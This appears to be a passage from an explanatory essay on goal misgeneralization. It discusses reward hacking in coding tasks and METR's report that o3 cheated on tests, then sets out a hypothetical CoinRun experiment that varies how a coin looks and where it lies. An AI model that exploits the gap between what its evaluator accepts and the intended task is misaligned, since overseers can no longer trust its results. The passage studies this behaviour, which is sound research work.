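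A model can also represent the proxy without pursuing it, just as it can represent the user's wishes without acting on them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separately scores whether a model's reasoning considers the intended task, predicts what the evaluator will accept, and finds a way to exploit the difference. In its coding tasks, visible cheating appeared only in models that also showed a measurable grasp of the evaluator, but safety training could partly suppress cheating in models that had this grasp.

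Whether these cases are goal misgeneralization depends on how the models were trained. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in the tests, and thinks it had learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating. In that case the training reward was wrongly specified, and the model carried the habit over into the tests. If high scores in training had come only from honest solutions, then pursuing the score would be a proxy that matched the intended goal in training but not later, like running to the right in the coin game. Someone without access to the training records can't tell which happened. In either case, being able to state the user's intention didn't ensure that the model acted on it.

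### A test that crosses depiction with position

Researchers could also use CoinRun to separate what an agent recognizes from what it pursues. In a hypothetical test, they vary how the coin looks, using the original picture, a black-and-white sketch or the written word "coin". They also vary where it lies, placing it either at the end of the level or on a ledge away from the direct route. Touching the coin always ends the level. The table shows what different kinds of agent should do.

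| Agent | Original coin on the ledge | Sketch on the ledge | Word on the ledge | Any of the three at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the end, recognizes only the original | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it | Reaches it |
| Runs to the end, also recognizes sketches | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it | Reaches it |
| Pursues coins, recognizes only the original | Goes to it | Passes it | Passes it | Reaches it |
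| Pursues coins, also recognizes sketches | Goes to it | Goes to it | Passes it | Reaches it |
| Pursues coins, also connects the word with them | Goes to it | Goes to it | Goes to it | Reaches it |

The last column is the same for every agent. An agent that runs to the end will touch whatever lies there, and so will one that is looking for coins but doesn't recognize the sketch, because it has to keep moving right to search the level. If both reach the end 98% of the time, the likelihood ratio between "pursues coins" and "runs to the end" is 0.98 / 0.98, or 1. Even a thousand successes with a sketched coin at the end would then not show which goal the agent has, or whether it recognized the sketch. Only a failure would be informative, because an agent that stops short of the sketch or jumps over it may have mistaken it for an enemy.

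To use invented figures, an agent that simply runs to the end might touch the coin on the ledge by accident 10% of the time, while one that pursues coins and recognizes this one might reach it 90% of the time. Each time the agent got the coin, the evidence would then favour pursuit over accident by 9 to 1. The engineers could measure the accident rate by making the coin invisible, as Langosco and colleagues did.

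The engineers should first test the agent with the original coin on the ledge. If the agent ignores that coin, its response to the sketch can't show whether it recognizes sketches, which is why the first two rows are identical. If it goes to the original but ignores the sketch, either it didn't recognize the sketch or its goal was narrower than the designers thought, perhaps "touch the yellow disc". If it goes to both, it might be attracted to anything unfamiliar, so the engineers also need to test it with a sketch of something else, such as a crate, on the same ledge.

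The word is a fair test only for agents that could have learned to connect it with coins, such as those built on a model that links pictures with text. An agent trained only on the game has had no chance to make that connection, so we could learn nothing from its failure. The engineers should also check that the word is still legible after the game shrinks its picture to 64 by 64 pixels, since similar shrinking erased many of the lines in the maze.

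Some rows predict the same path for the agent, so the engineers have to look inside the network to distinguish them. They could train a simple program, like the one suggested for the maze agents, to tell from the network's activity whether a level contains a sketched coin or a sketched crate. They could also reward the agent for collecting sketched coins on the ledge, reward another agent for collecting sketched crates, and compare how many levels each needs to learn this. If the agent rewarded for coins learns much faster, it was probably already treating the sketch as a coin.
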